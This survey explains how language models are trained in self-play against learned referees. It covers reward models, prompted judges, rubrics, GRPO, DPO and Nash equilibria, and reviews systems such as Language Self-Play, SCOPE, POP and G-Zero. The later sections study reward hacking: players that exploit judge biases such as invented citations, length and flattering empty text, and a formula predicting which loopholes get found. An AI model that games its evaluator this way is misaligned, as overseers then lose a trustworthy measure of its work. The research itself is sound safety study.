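# Learned model referees in open-ended language self-play

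## What is a learned referee, and when does self-play need one?

Self-play, which comes from board games, trains a program by having it compete with copies of itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way, without imitating human games. The rules determined the winner of each game, and the training needed no other outside signal.

Researchers now apply self-play to language models, the systems behind chatbots, where games often have no clear result. If two copies of a model each write an essay on rent control, there is no rule for deciding which is better. Developers therefore often use another model to judge the essays, and the writers learn from its verdict as a reward. The judging model is a learned referee, also called a judge, reward model, critic or discriminator in research papers. The models trained to win its verdict are the players.

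### Language games that a program can settle

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats a language model as a policy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and training makes some texts more likely and others less likely.

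Some language games have a verifiable reward, which can be determined by rules, an answer key or running a program, without anyone's opinion. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model invents small programming puzzles and solves them, while a code executor runs the programs to establish the right answers and check the model's own. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a Challenger that writes problems with a Solver that attempts them, and takes the majority vote among the Solver's attempts as the correct answer.

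The vote is a weaker check than the executor. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that voting can reinforce an answer that is consistent but wrong. Voting also requires answers that can match. Ten attempts at an equation may agree on 42, and the vote in *R-Zero* counts that agreement, but ten essays on rent control will all differ. Counting the positions they take would measure which opinion the model expresses most often, and an essay can argue well for a less common one.

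Yu and colleagues also surveyed the self-play literature by task and found it concentrated in domains with a checkable result, which limits what is known about learned referees in other domains. In mathematics, a researcher can let a model referee the game and then compare its verdicts with an answer key. An essay contest has no answer key, so a referee's error rate in mathematics is at best a hint about its error rate on essays.

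*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attempts open-ended self-play without a referee. One model writes a question and a hint, another answers with and without the hint, and training favours the hinted answer. Nothing in the loop checks that the hinted answer is better, and the method's theoretical guarantee depends on how often it is. The reported gains are 5.21 points on AIME 25, a mathematics competition with an answer key, and 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, which is scored by a model, so the evidence for open-ended improvement still depends on a model referee at evaluation.

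### The forms a referee takes

The oldest form in language-model training is the scalar reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and a text y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Developers train it on preference pairs: people read two texts and mark the better one. The link between the marks and the number is usually the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

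The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Training adjusts r to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If y scores 0.85 higher than y′, the predicted chance that the rater prefers y is 70%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces this method to two 2022 systems, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Both use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy trains against a reward model that imitates human raters.

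A prompted judge needs no such training. Developers give a general language model the question, the text and an instruction to assess it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. This result did much to establish the practice, but the study tested ordinary chatbot answers from models that had not been trained to get high ratings from GPT-4.

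Either kind of referee can work pointwise, scoring one text at a time, or pairwise, comparing two and picking the better one. The Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs but scores pointwise. Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to fluctuate more if the judge model changes, while the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of texts. For eight essays, pointwise scoring takes eight readings and a full set of comparisons takes 28, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Reading both orders helps catch verdicts that depend on position. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places in only 65% of cases.

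*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mainly used pointwise judges to save compute. The judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If a judge gave 6 and 7 a probability of one half each, the reward was 6.5, which is a finer training signal than a whole-number score.

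A referee may also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it scores one by one. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone can mislead a judge. Without a rubric, the judges' average accuracy ran from 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5; with one, it ran from 0.64 to 0.84. But the source of the rubric matters. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rubrics a model wrote from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points against no rubric in all four comparisons, while the paper's own refined rubrics raised it by 3 to 17 points. One of the paper's two test sets mixes knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so part of this evidence comes from tasks where correctness is easier to establish than in an essay.

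### From a verdict to a change in the weights

Policy-gradient training raises the probability of texts that earned more than a baseline and lowers the probability of texts that earned less. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the player writes a group of texts for the same prompt, the referee scores each one, and text i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

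The update then raises the probability of every token in the text if A_i is positive and lowers it if A_i is negative, with a limit on how much any one step can gain from a large change in probability.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the scores and uses pairs, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. It minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

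where π is the policy in training, π_ref a frozen earlier copy, and β a constant that governs how far π may stray from that copy. Lowering this quantity makes the winner more probable relative to the loser than it was under the copy.

Both methods discard the absolute quality of the work. Suppose a referee gives four essays a 1 and four a 2. GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 8 and 9. Neither formula includes the reason for a verdict, so a text that won through the referee's mistake is reinforced as strongly as one that deserved to win.

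### The game that self-play is solving

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) formulates the pairwise contest as a game. For a prompt x, the referee supplies P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that text y beats text y′. The probabilities in the two directions must add up to one, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). Each player chooses a policy. The probability that policy π beats policy π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts and the texts the two policies produce.

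Subtracting one half turns this into a payoff, P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2, which is positive for the player that wins more often and negative by the same amount for the other. The game is then zero-sum. (Munos and colleagues leave P as it is and get a constant-sum game, with the same solutions.) Self-play looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2.

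When both players use such a policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing policy alone. Because the players have the same options and the payoffs mirror each other, the value of the game is zero.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that training one model is enough, even though the game has two players. It uses the payoff 2P − 1, twice the one above, and shows that when a suitable learning algorithm plays against its own current policy, the average of its policies over training approaches the equilibrium. In practice, the model writes several answers, the referee compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. Swamy and colleagues tested this on continuous control tasks, not on text. Munos and colleagues tested their related method on text summaries,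 but another language model, PaLM 2 Large, picked the winners in the final evaluation, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether people would have liked the summaries better.

### Three essays in a circle

Where one reward function explains all of a referee's preferences, the equilibrium is simply the policy that maximises it, and the game adds nothing. The difference shows when preferences run in a circle. Take three styles of essay: A argues from anecdote, B from statistics, C from indignation. The referee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The payoffs to the style in each row are:

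| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Let a player write styles A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who always writes A earns 0.2b − 0.2c on average, one who always writes B earns 0.2c − 0.2a, and one who always writes C earns 0.2a − 0.2b. Since the value of the game is zero, none of these averages can be positive at equilibrium. That requires b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so all three probabilities must be one third. Every style wins half its games against this mixture, since (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5.

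Simple self-play can miss that point. If the player always writes A, the best reply is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. After three rounds the player is back to the essays it started with, even though each round had a 70% win rate over the one before. One remedy is to average over past policies. Munos and colleagues instead match the current policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in plain self-play updates and adds a stabilising step to them.

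A referee's verdicts can form a circle of this sort even when every rater it learns from is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters and three answers. From best to worst, one rater ranks the answers 3, 1, 2, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three then prefer answer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A referee that learns to predict a randomly chosen rater reproduces the circle. The example doesn't show how common such circles are in real verdicts on essays.

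The 50% win rate at equilibrium doesn't measure quality, because any policy wins half its games against itself by the symmetry of P. All three styles could rely on the same invented statistic without changing the table. If we add an empty but flattering essay D, which the referee prefers to each of the others with probability 0.9, the equilibrium moves entirely to D and the self-play win rate is still 50%. The game guarantees only a policy that no rival can beat under this referee, so the value of that policy depends on the referee.

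### Exploitation and drift

Essay D is an example of referee exploitation, in which a player's score rises because of the referee's errors rather than because the work is better. This can happen with a frozen referee, one whose weights don't change while the players train. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained players against them. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the players' reward kept rising while the scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Those scores are an imperfect measure of good writing, but they were the standard the small judges had been trained to copy.

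Referee drift is a change over rounds in the score or verdict that a referee gives to the same text. It arises with a co-evolving referee, which learns in the same loop as the players, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a self-rewarding model that grades its own answers. Drift can occur even if human taste stays the same. A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this imposed consistency the "decisive disadvantage" of such formulas. Munos and colleagues prove that what the model learns instead depends on the texts in its training data, because the best fit reproduces each text's average win rate against that collection.

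In the essay example, if half the training texts are in style B and a quarter each in A and C, A wins 55% of its comparisons on average, B 50% and C 45%. The model therefore scores A highest and C lowest, even though raters choose C over A 70% of the time. Players trained on those scores write more in style A, so the next collection might be half A and a quarter each B and C. C then wins 55%, A 50% and B 45%, and the refitted model ranks C first, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

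A frozen referee with a fixed prompt avoids this, but its errors remain and the players can keep exploiting them. Updating the referee may remove those errors, but then a 6 from round two and an 8 from round nine come from different versions of the referee, and they can't be compared until the round-nine version has rescored the round-two essays.

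## How does a round of self-play work when a model decides the winner?

In the essay contests described so far, both players had the same job. Several recent systems instead use a challenger that writes tasks and a solver that answers them, as *R-Zero* does, but train both on a referee's scores for the answers. The challenger replaces the human-written prompts that training otherwise needs. But a wrong score now misleads both the solver about its answers and the challenger about which tasks are worth setting.

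### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, Meta's small open Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for both roles. The model writes tasks meant to stress-test another model when given a special prompt, and otherwise answers the tasks it is given. The referee is Skywork-Reward-V2, a frozen scalar reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data. The method is data-free only in that it needs no training prompts, because its standard for a good answer still comes from that preference data.

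A round goes as follows:

1. The challenger writes N tasks, q_1 to q_N.
2. The solver writes several answers to each task.
3. The referee gives every answer a score R. The average score on task q_i is V(q_i).
4. Each answer gets the advantage R − V(q_i), which favours the better answers to that task. The challenger gets the reward −V(q_i) for the task, and the advantage V − V(q_i), where V is the average over all N tasks.
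5. One update changes the shared weights for both roles, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The game is again zero-sum. The penalty in step 5 matters more than usual because the challenger could otherwise produce low scores with meaningless strings. Even with the penalty, play in some experiments degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With an earlier referee, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver began answering most tasks in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help.

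To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a second score, the quality self-reward. The frozen starting model scores the task and the answer out of seven, with one point for each criterion met. Two criteria concern the task (whether it is identifiable, and whether it is clear and specific) and five concern the answer. The solver now earns R plus this score. The challenger earns −V(q_i) plus the average self-reward on the task, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then run "effectively, indefinitely", although the sample tasks they print stop at 1,500 iterations.

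GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval by comparing each trained model's answers with the starting model's. Ties count separately, so the starting model wins only a third of the time against itself. Language Self-Play won 40.6%, the version without the self-reward 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts 40.9%. Continuing with self-play from the reinforcement learning model raised its win rate to 43.1% with the self-reward and lowered it to 40.0% without it. The gain was uneven across the benchmark. The win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, a conversational part, but dropped on Koala, which consists of typical chatbot queries.

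GPT-4o's verdicts are the only outcome measure in these experiments, and they aren't fully independent of the training. Rising rewards had brought no improvement on AlpacaEval with the OpenAssistant referee, but they did with Skywork. The benchmark therefore helped to show which referee to use, and then also measured the results of training with that referee.

### Four answers to one task

Suppose the challenger asks whether a city should cap rents, the solver writes four answers, and the referee scores each answer from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.45.

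| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.35 | +1.61 |

Kuba and colleagues use the plain differences, and GRPO uses the last column. Either way, training makes answer 4 more likely and the others less likely.

The challenger's reward for this task is −0.45, which affects training only relative to the rewards for other tasks. Suppose the same batch contains an easy task, "What is rent control?", with an average score of 0.90, and a broken one, "Summarise the second objection in the attached report", with no report attached and an average score of 0.10. The challenger's average reward over the three tasks is −0.48, so its advantages are +0.03 for the rent-cap question, −0.42 for the easy task and +0.38 for the broken one. Training therefore pushes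 the challenger towards tasks with missing attachments, and the solver learns little from them because there is no good answer to reinforce.

The average may be low because the task is hard, because it is impossible, or because the referee undervalues good answers to it, and −V(q) is the same in all three cases. A code executor can at least reject a puzzle whose program doesn't run. Yu and colleagues point out that success rates can calibrate difficulty where answers can be checked, but that difficulty remains ill-defined in open domains.

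The sample tasks from Language Self-Play show how hard it is to separate difficult tasks from impossible ones. After 500 iterations, the challenger produced a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it produced a request for a functional submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language, including a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The solver described both later requests as extremely or highly challenging, "if not impossible", but attempted them. Its submarine design gave the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but the true figure is about 11 times.

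Adding the self-reward changes the order of the three invented tasks. If the self-reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averages 0.85 on the rent-cap question, 1.0 on the easy task and 0.3 on the broken one, the challenger earns 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively, so the rent-cap question ranks first. But this sum is highest where the starting model rates an exchange well and the reward model rates the answers badly. That is true of clear, hard tasks, but also of tasks on which the two models simply disagree.

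### SCOPE: tasks that the solver half manages

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) rewards the challenger for tasks of medium difficulty. The challenger, solver and referee all start as the same model. Training then updates the challenger and solver separately, while the referee stays a frozen copy of the original.

The challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material, and writes a question, a summarising task, a planning task or a writing task based on it. The referee first rejects tasks that have nothing to do with the article or that refer to things the solver couldn't identify by searching. For each task that passes, it uses the article to write a rubric of at least three criteria. The solver never sees the article or the rubric. It gets only the task and has to find what it needs by searching. It makes eight attempts, the referee marks every criterion as met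 or not met, and an attempt's score g is the share of criteria it meets. With ḡ as the average over the attempts, the challenger's difficulty reward is

f(ḡ) = 1 − |ḡ − 0.5| / 0.5.

The reward is 1 when the average is one half, and 0 when every attempt completely fails or succeeds. For the three invented tasks above it would be 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20, so the broken task no longer earns more than the rent-cap question. After 20 training steps, the updated challenger writes a new batch of tasks. Tasks whose average referee score is outside 0.2 to 0.8 are dropped, which would remove both the easy task and the broken one. The solver then trains on the rest for 20 steps. The main experiments ran three such rounds.

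The hidden article is what gives a referee no stronger than the untrained solver something to teach. Kwan and colleagues express this as a condition on the rubric G, the article d and the task q:

I(G; d | q) = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d) > 0.

H measures uncertainty, so the left side is how much a solver can learn about the rubric from the article beyond what it can learn from the task. If this were zero, the solver could work out the whole rubric from the task, and its score would not depend on finding anything.

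A bad task can still get a medium score. If a rubric is so vague that the referee passes half of on-topic answers more or less at random, the average is 0.5 and the challenger gets the full reward. Something close to this happened when Kwan and colleagues removed the checks on tasks. The challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still got moderate scores. On Qwen3-8B, the strongest of their three models, the benchmark average ended at 37.4, compared with 37.7 for the untrained model and 43.1 for full SCOPE.

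A length penalty also counters the referee's tendency to score longer answers higher. It leaves the rubric score unchanged for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, then multiplies it by a factor that falls smoothly to 0.05 at 2,048 tokens. At 1,536 tokens the factor is 0.525, so an answer that meets every criterion scores about the same as a short one that meets half of them. Without the penalty, the solver cut its hidden reasoning to make room for longer visible answers, and the benchmark average fell to 32.8. Both weakened versions had stayed close to the full one through the second round, so a two-round experiment would have shown little wrong with either.

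### What SCOPE gained

Kwan and colleagues averaged scores across eight open-ended benchmarks covering research reports, scholarly questions, planning, health advice, general assistance and creative writing. They compared SCOPE with GRPO training on about 9,000 curated prompts, which used the same kind of frozen referee but with rubrics from stronger models.

| Model | Before training | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
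|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

Another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, produced all of these scores. It had no part in the training, so the gains don't just reflect the training referee's biases. But a bias that both models share, such as one toward answers packed with names and dates, would raise both scores. The better evidence comes from seven sets of short factual questions, where averages rose by 7.8 to 13.8 points. A model (gpt-5-mini) also graded these, but a grader is much harder to mislead about a short answer when the correct one is known. These results confirm that the solver got better at finding facts.

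The case is weaker for creative writing. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 24.9 to 28.4, and Kwan and colleagues take gains like this as a sign that skills from document-based tasks carry over. But when they left writing tasks out of the training mix, the score fell to 20.3, below the untrained model's. This suggests that the gain depended on practising writing, and nobody had checked how well the referee judged writing.

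When Kwan and colleagues froze the challenger after the first round, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the challenger kept training. The solver's average rubric score on the frozen challenger's tasks rose to 0.71 because the tasks had become too easy. When both roles trained, the average stayed near one half (0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 in successive rounds). The training score therefore can't show whether the solver is improving, much as a model's win rate against itself stays at 50% however strong it gets.

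They also tested whether grading or rubric writing limits the result, by varying the size of the model used for each during one round of solver training. Using graders of 4 to 32 billion parameters moved the benchmark average by only 0.7 points. Compared with the standard 8-billion-parameter rubric writer, a 4-billion one lowered the average by 2.8 points, and a 32-billion one raised it by just 0.5. The small model's rubrics often left out facts from the article, so any answer on the topic could meet them. The larger models' rubrics required particular dates, sums of money and names.

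That finding explains much of why SCOPE works, but it also limits how far the result generalizes. When a rubric asks for a date and a name, the grader is mostly checking facts, which a small model can do. For the rent-cap essay, an article could supply the date of a law or the size of a rent increase, but it could not settle whether the argument should persuade anyone. The referee would have to grade a criterion about persuasiveness by its own opinion.

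### Rubrics from pre-training text

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden document in a simpler loop called POP. Qwen-2.5-7B performs every step. It reads a medical article, a book abstract or a web page, then writes a query and a reference answer. It writes 32 candidate answers without seeing the text. It then writes a rubric of at most five criteria while seeing the text, the reference answer and up to ten of the candidates, and grades each candidate 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion. DPO training uses the highest-scoring candidate as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and skips pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. The query writer is not rewarded for difficulty, so training doesn't encourage it to write bad tasks, but nothing makes the tasks harder as the model improves.

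Using only the highest- and lowest-scored answers makes up for a rather poor referee. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics and rank the same medical answers. Its rankings correlated with the model's at only 0.34 across all candidates. For the chosen pairs, GPT-4o-mini ranked the winner at least as high as the loser 85% of the time, so about one pair in seven still teaches the wrong preference by GPT-4o-mini's standard. When the rubric writer couldn't see the hidden document, the figure was 82%, so the document helped less than one might expect. With the same rubrics, the model also gave its own answers higher scores than GPT-4o-mini did more than half the time. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so generous scores do no harm unless they push good and mediocre answers up to the same maximum.

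GPT-4.1-mini scored the main open-ended results. The pretrained model gained 2.9 points on health questions, 2.0 on creative writing and 3.9 on general requests, and the instruction-tuned version gained 0.8, 2.8 and 3.7. IFEval is the one main benchmark that doesn't rely on grading by a model, because it tests explicit constraints, such as word limits, that a program can check. On IFEval, the pretrained model rose from 31.8 to 36.7 and the instruction-tuned version from 70.3 to 72.3. But the pretrained model reached 37.5 when trained only to imitate its own reference answers, with no rubric or grading, so the referee showed an advantage on this benchmark only for the instruction-tuned model.

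### G-Zero: a hint in place of a referee

G-Zero, from Huang and colleagues (a different team), goes further and trains on hinted answers without a referee. The proposer, the model that writes the query q and the hint h, earns more when the hint lowers the probability of the other model's unaided answer a, which has T tokens:

δ = (1/T) Σ_t [log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t)].

A δ of 0.05 means the hint lowers the probability of a typical token by about 5%. A hint should change little if the query is easy or the hint is empty, so a large δ should indicate a hard query with a useful hint. Penalties discourage long hints and repeated questions, which would otherwise be easy ways to raise the reward. The answering model, called the generator, then trains by DPO on pairs in which the hinted answer always wins.

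But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, whether or not the answer improves. A hint to answer in Latin, for example, would also make the original words far less probable. The training partly guards against this by keeping only the pairs in the lower half of the δ range, even though the proposer learns to increase δ. Huang and colleagues suspect that hints with a high δ often reveal the solution, and they worry that answers very far from the generator's usual ones destabilise DPO. The filter removes extreme changes, but it doesn't distinguish hints that make the answer slightly worse from those that make it slightly better.

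The headline gains in mathematics (AIME 25) and open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) come from different models. Qwen3-8B-Base made the gain on AIME 25, but its AlpacaEval score, which a larger Qwen model judged, fell from 8.94 to 8.47. It fell even though over 70% of Qwen's first-round training pairs came from advice, writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the gain on AlpacaEval but rose by only 0.21 points on AIME 25. On the strictest IFEval measure, which needs no judge, Qwen gained 0.7 points and Llama gained 1.1.

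### Where the verdict comes from

None of these four systems trains its referee during self-play, whereas in *J-Zero* (2026) a judge evolves together with the challenger and the solver. The four systems also have no opponent that argues against the solver, as debate training does. Any advantage the referee has must therefore come from its earlier training or from information the solver cannot see.

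| System | What picks the better answer | What it has that the solver lacks | What scored the reported gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | A separate reward model, plus a quality score from the starting model | Earlier training on preference data, but no extra information about the task | GPT-4o |
| SCOPE | A frozen copy of the starting model | The source article, from which it writes the rubric | gpt-5.4-mini; gpt-5-mini for short factual questions |
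| POP | The starting model | The source text, a reference answer and rival answers, all used to write the rubric | GPT-4.1-mini; a program for IFEval |
| G-Zero | A fixed rule that the hinted answer wins | The hint | A larger Qwen model for AlpacaEval; a program or answer key for IFEval and AIME |

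## How do players come to exploit the referee?

An exploit can appear in self-play without anyone designing it. Every referee regularly overrates certain kinds of text. The players write many texts, and a few happen to be of an overrated kind. Training reinforces whatever wins, so it makes that kind of text more common.

Suppose a referee overrates essays on rent control that cite an invented study, and 5% of the first essays cite one (odds of 1 to 19). If each round of training doubles those odds, the share reaches 63% after five rounds, even if the players never plan to deceive the referee.

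### The errors a referee starts with

Researchers have documented that model referees prefer long answers, a confident tone, elaborate formatting and text like their own. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, measured several of these preferences in recent models. To test tone, formatting and citations, they paired a correct answer that was plain or hesitant with a wrong answer that had the attractive feature. To test length, they used an existing test built on mathematics problems. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose the correct answer.

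| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Invented citations reduced accuracy the most, and Gemma's accuracy against them was close to chance. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the added feature, since a judge can also misjudge a pair without it. The questions all had correct answers, and Yin and colleagues caution that the results may not transfer to creative writing. The biases could well be stronger there, because a judge of essays often has no false answer to weigh against an attractive style.

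Biases also change between generations of models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts beyond chance in the older judges, but at most 6% in the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five newer judges marked them down. Emotional rewriting and invented citations still swayed the newer judges. In this study an invented citation could make a good answer lose, whereas in Yin and colleagues' test citations helped bad answers win, so whether a citation helps or hurts seems to depend on the judge and on how the citation is written.

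Players can exploit a penalty as well as a bonus. If the referee distrusts citations, players can raise their scores by leaving out real ones. A bias can also affect training without changing any verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing a judgment. Under four of the biases, including those for citations and emotional tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. If that probability is the reward, training still favours the irrelevant feature.

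A referee's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because that text may be better. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that models judging images and text together tend to score their own outputs higher. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with an independent judgment of the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead tests whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than those of an equally capable model. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), some studies still find a preference for the judge's own model family after adjusting for quality.

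When one model writes all the competing essays, giving each the same bonus has no effect, because GRPO and DPO depend only on how the essays score relative to each other. But if the referee gives a larger bonus to essays that are more typical of the model, training would favour typical essays over unusual ones, even when the unusual ones are better.

### Which error the players find first

An error does no harm if the players never write the kind of text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict exploitation from a quantity they call exposure:

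exposure = N × (share of the player's texts with the pattern) × (the referee's false-positive rate on it).

N is the number of texts per training step, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the referee accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern receives per step.

Lyu and colleagues trained the player, a small Qwen model, with GRPO on mathematics problems, using models as referees to compare its answers with the correct ones. The player could exploit the referees with degenerate answers containing no mathematical work, but it naturally produced these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for exploitation to start. They therefore planted such answers in its earlier fine-tuning data.

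Players exploited the referee in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, but it was the pattern the referee accepted most readily in only six. In a further test, the referee accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another 61% of the time, but the player wrote the second several times as often, and it took hold first.

High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect referees from exploitation. A referee with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate referee accepted two of the planted patterns on over 60% of problems.

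The player exploited the referee only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted, so an exploit is reinforced most where honest attempts usually fail. If the referee accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. If it accepts six, each gets 0.58.

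A worse exploit may also replace the first one. Once most texts in a group use the same pattern, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the referee accepts that pattern, and only texts with a higher acceptance rate still gain. In three of four runs where the more readily accepted pattern started out rarer, it later replaced the pattern that had first taken over.

Players may find the usual biases of essay referees more easily than planted non-answers, which are very different from essays. Every essay has a length and a tone, so training can change both from the first step. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on referee errors, describes an experiment in which judges were deliberately given eight biases. Players exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task.

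### Over-optimisation of reward models

The rise and fall that exploitation produces was known before language-model self-play became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, whose labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of texts, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

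They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_init(y | x)] over texts from the new policy π, where π_init is the starting policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

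Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n texts and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, which gives a divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend partly on the size of the proxy and its training data.

In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 texts. When the proxy is used to choose from 60,000 texts, over forty times as many, d rises to about 3.16 and the gold score drops to 1.16.

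Random noise doesn't explain the drop. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any increase in the proxy's score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows among the texts the proxy scores highest.

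Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. Penalizing divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

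Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the role of preference data. In a simplified model where the gold rewards of different texts are independent and normally distributed, the average real gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

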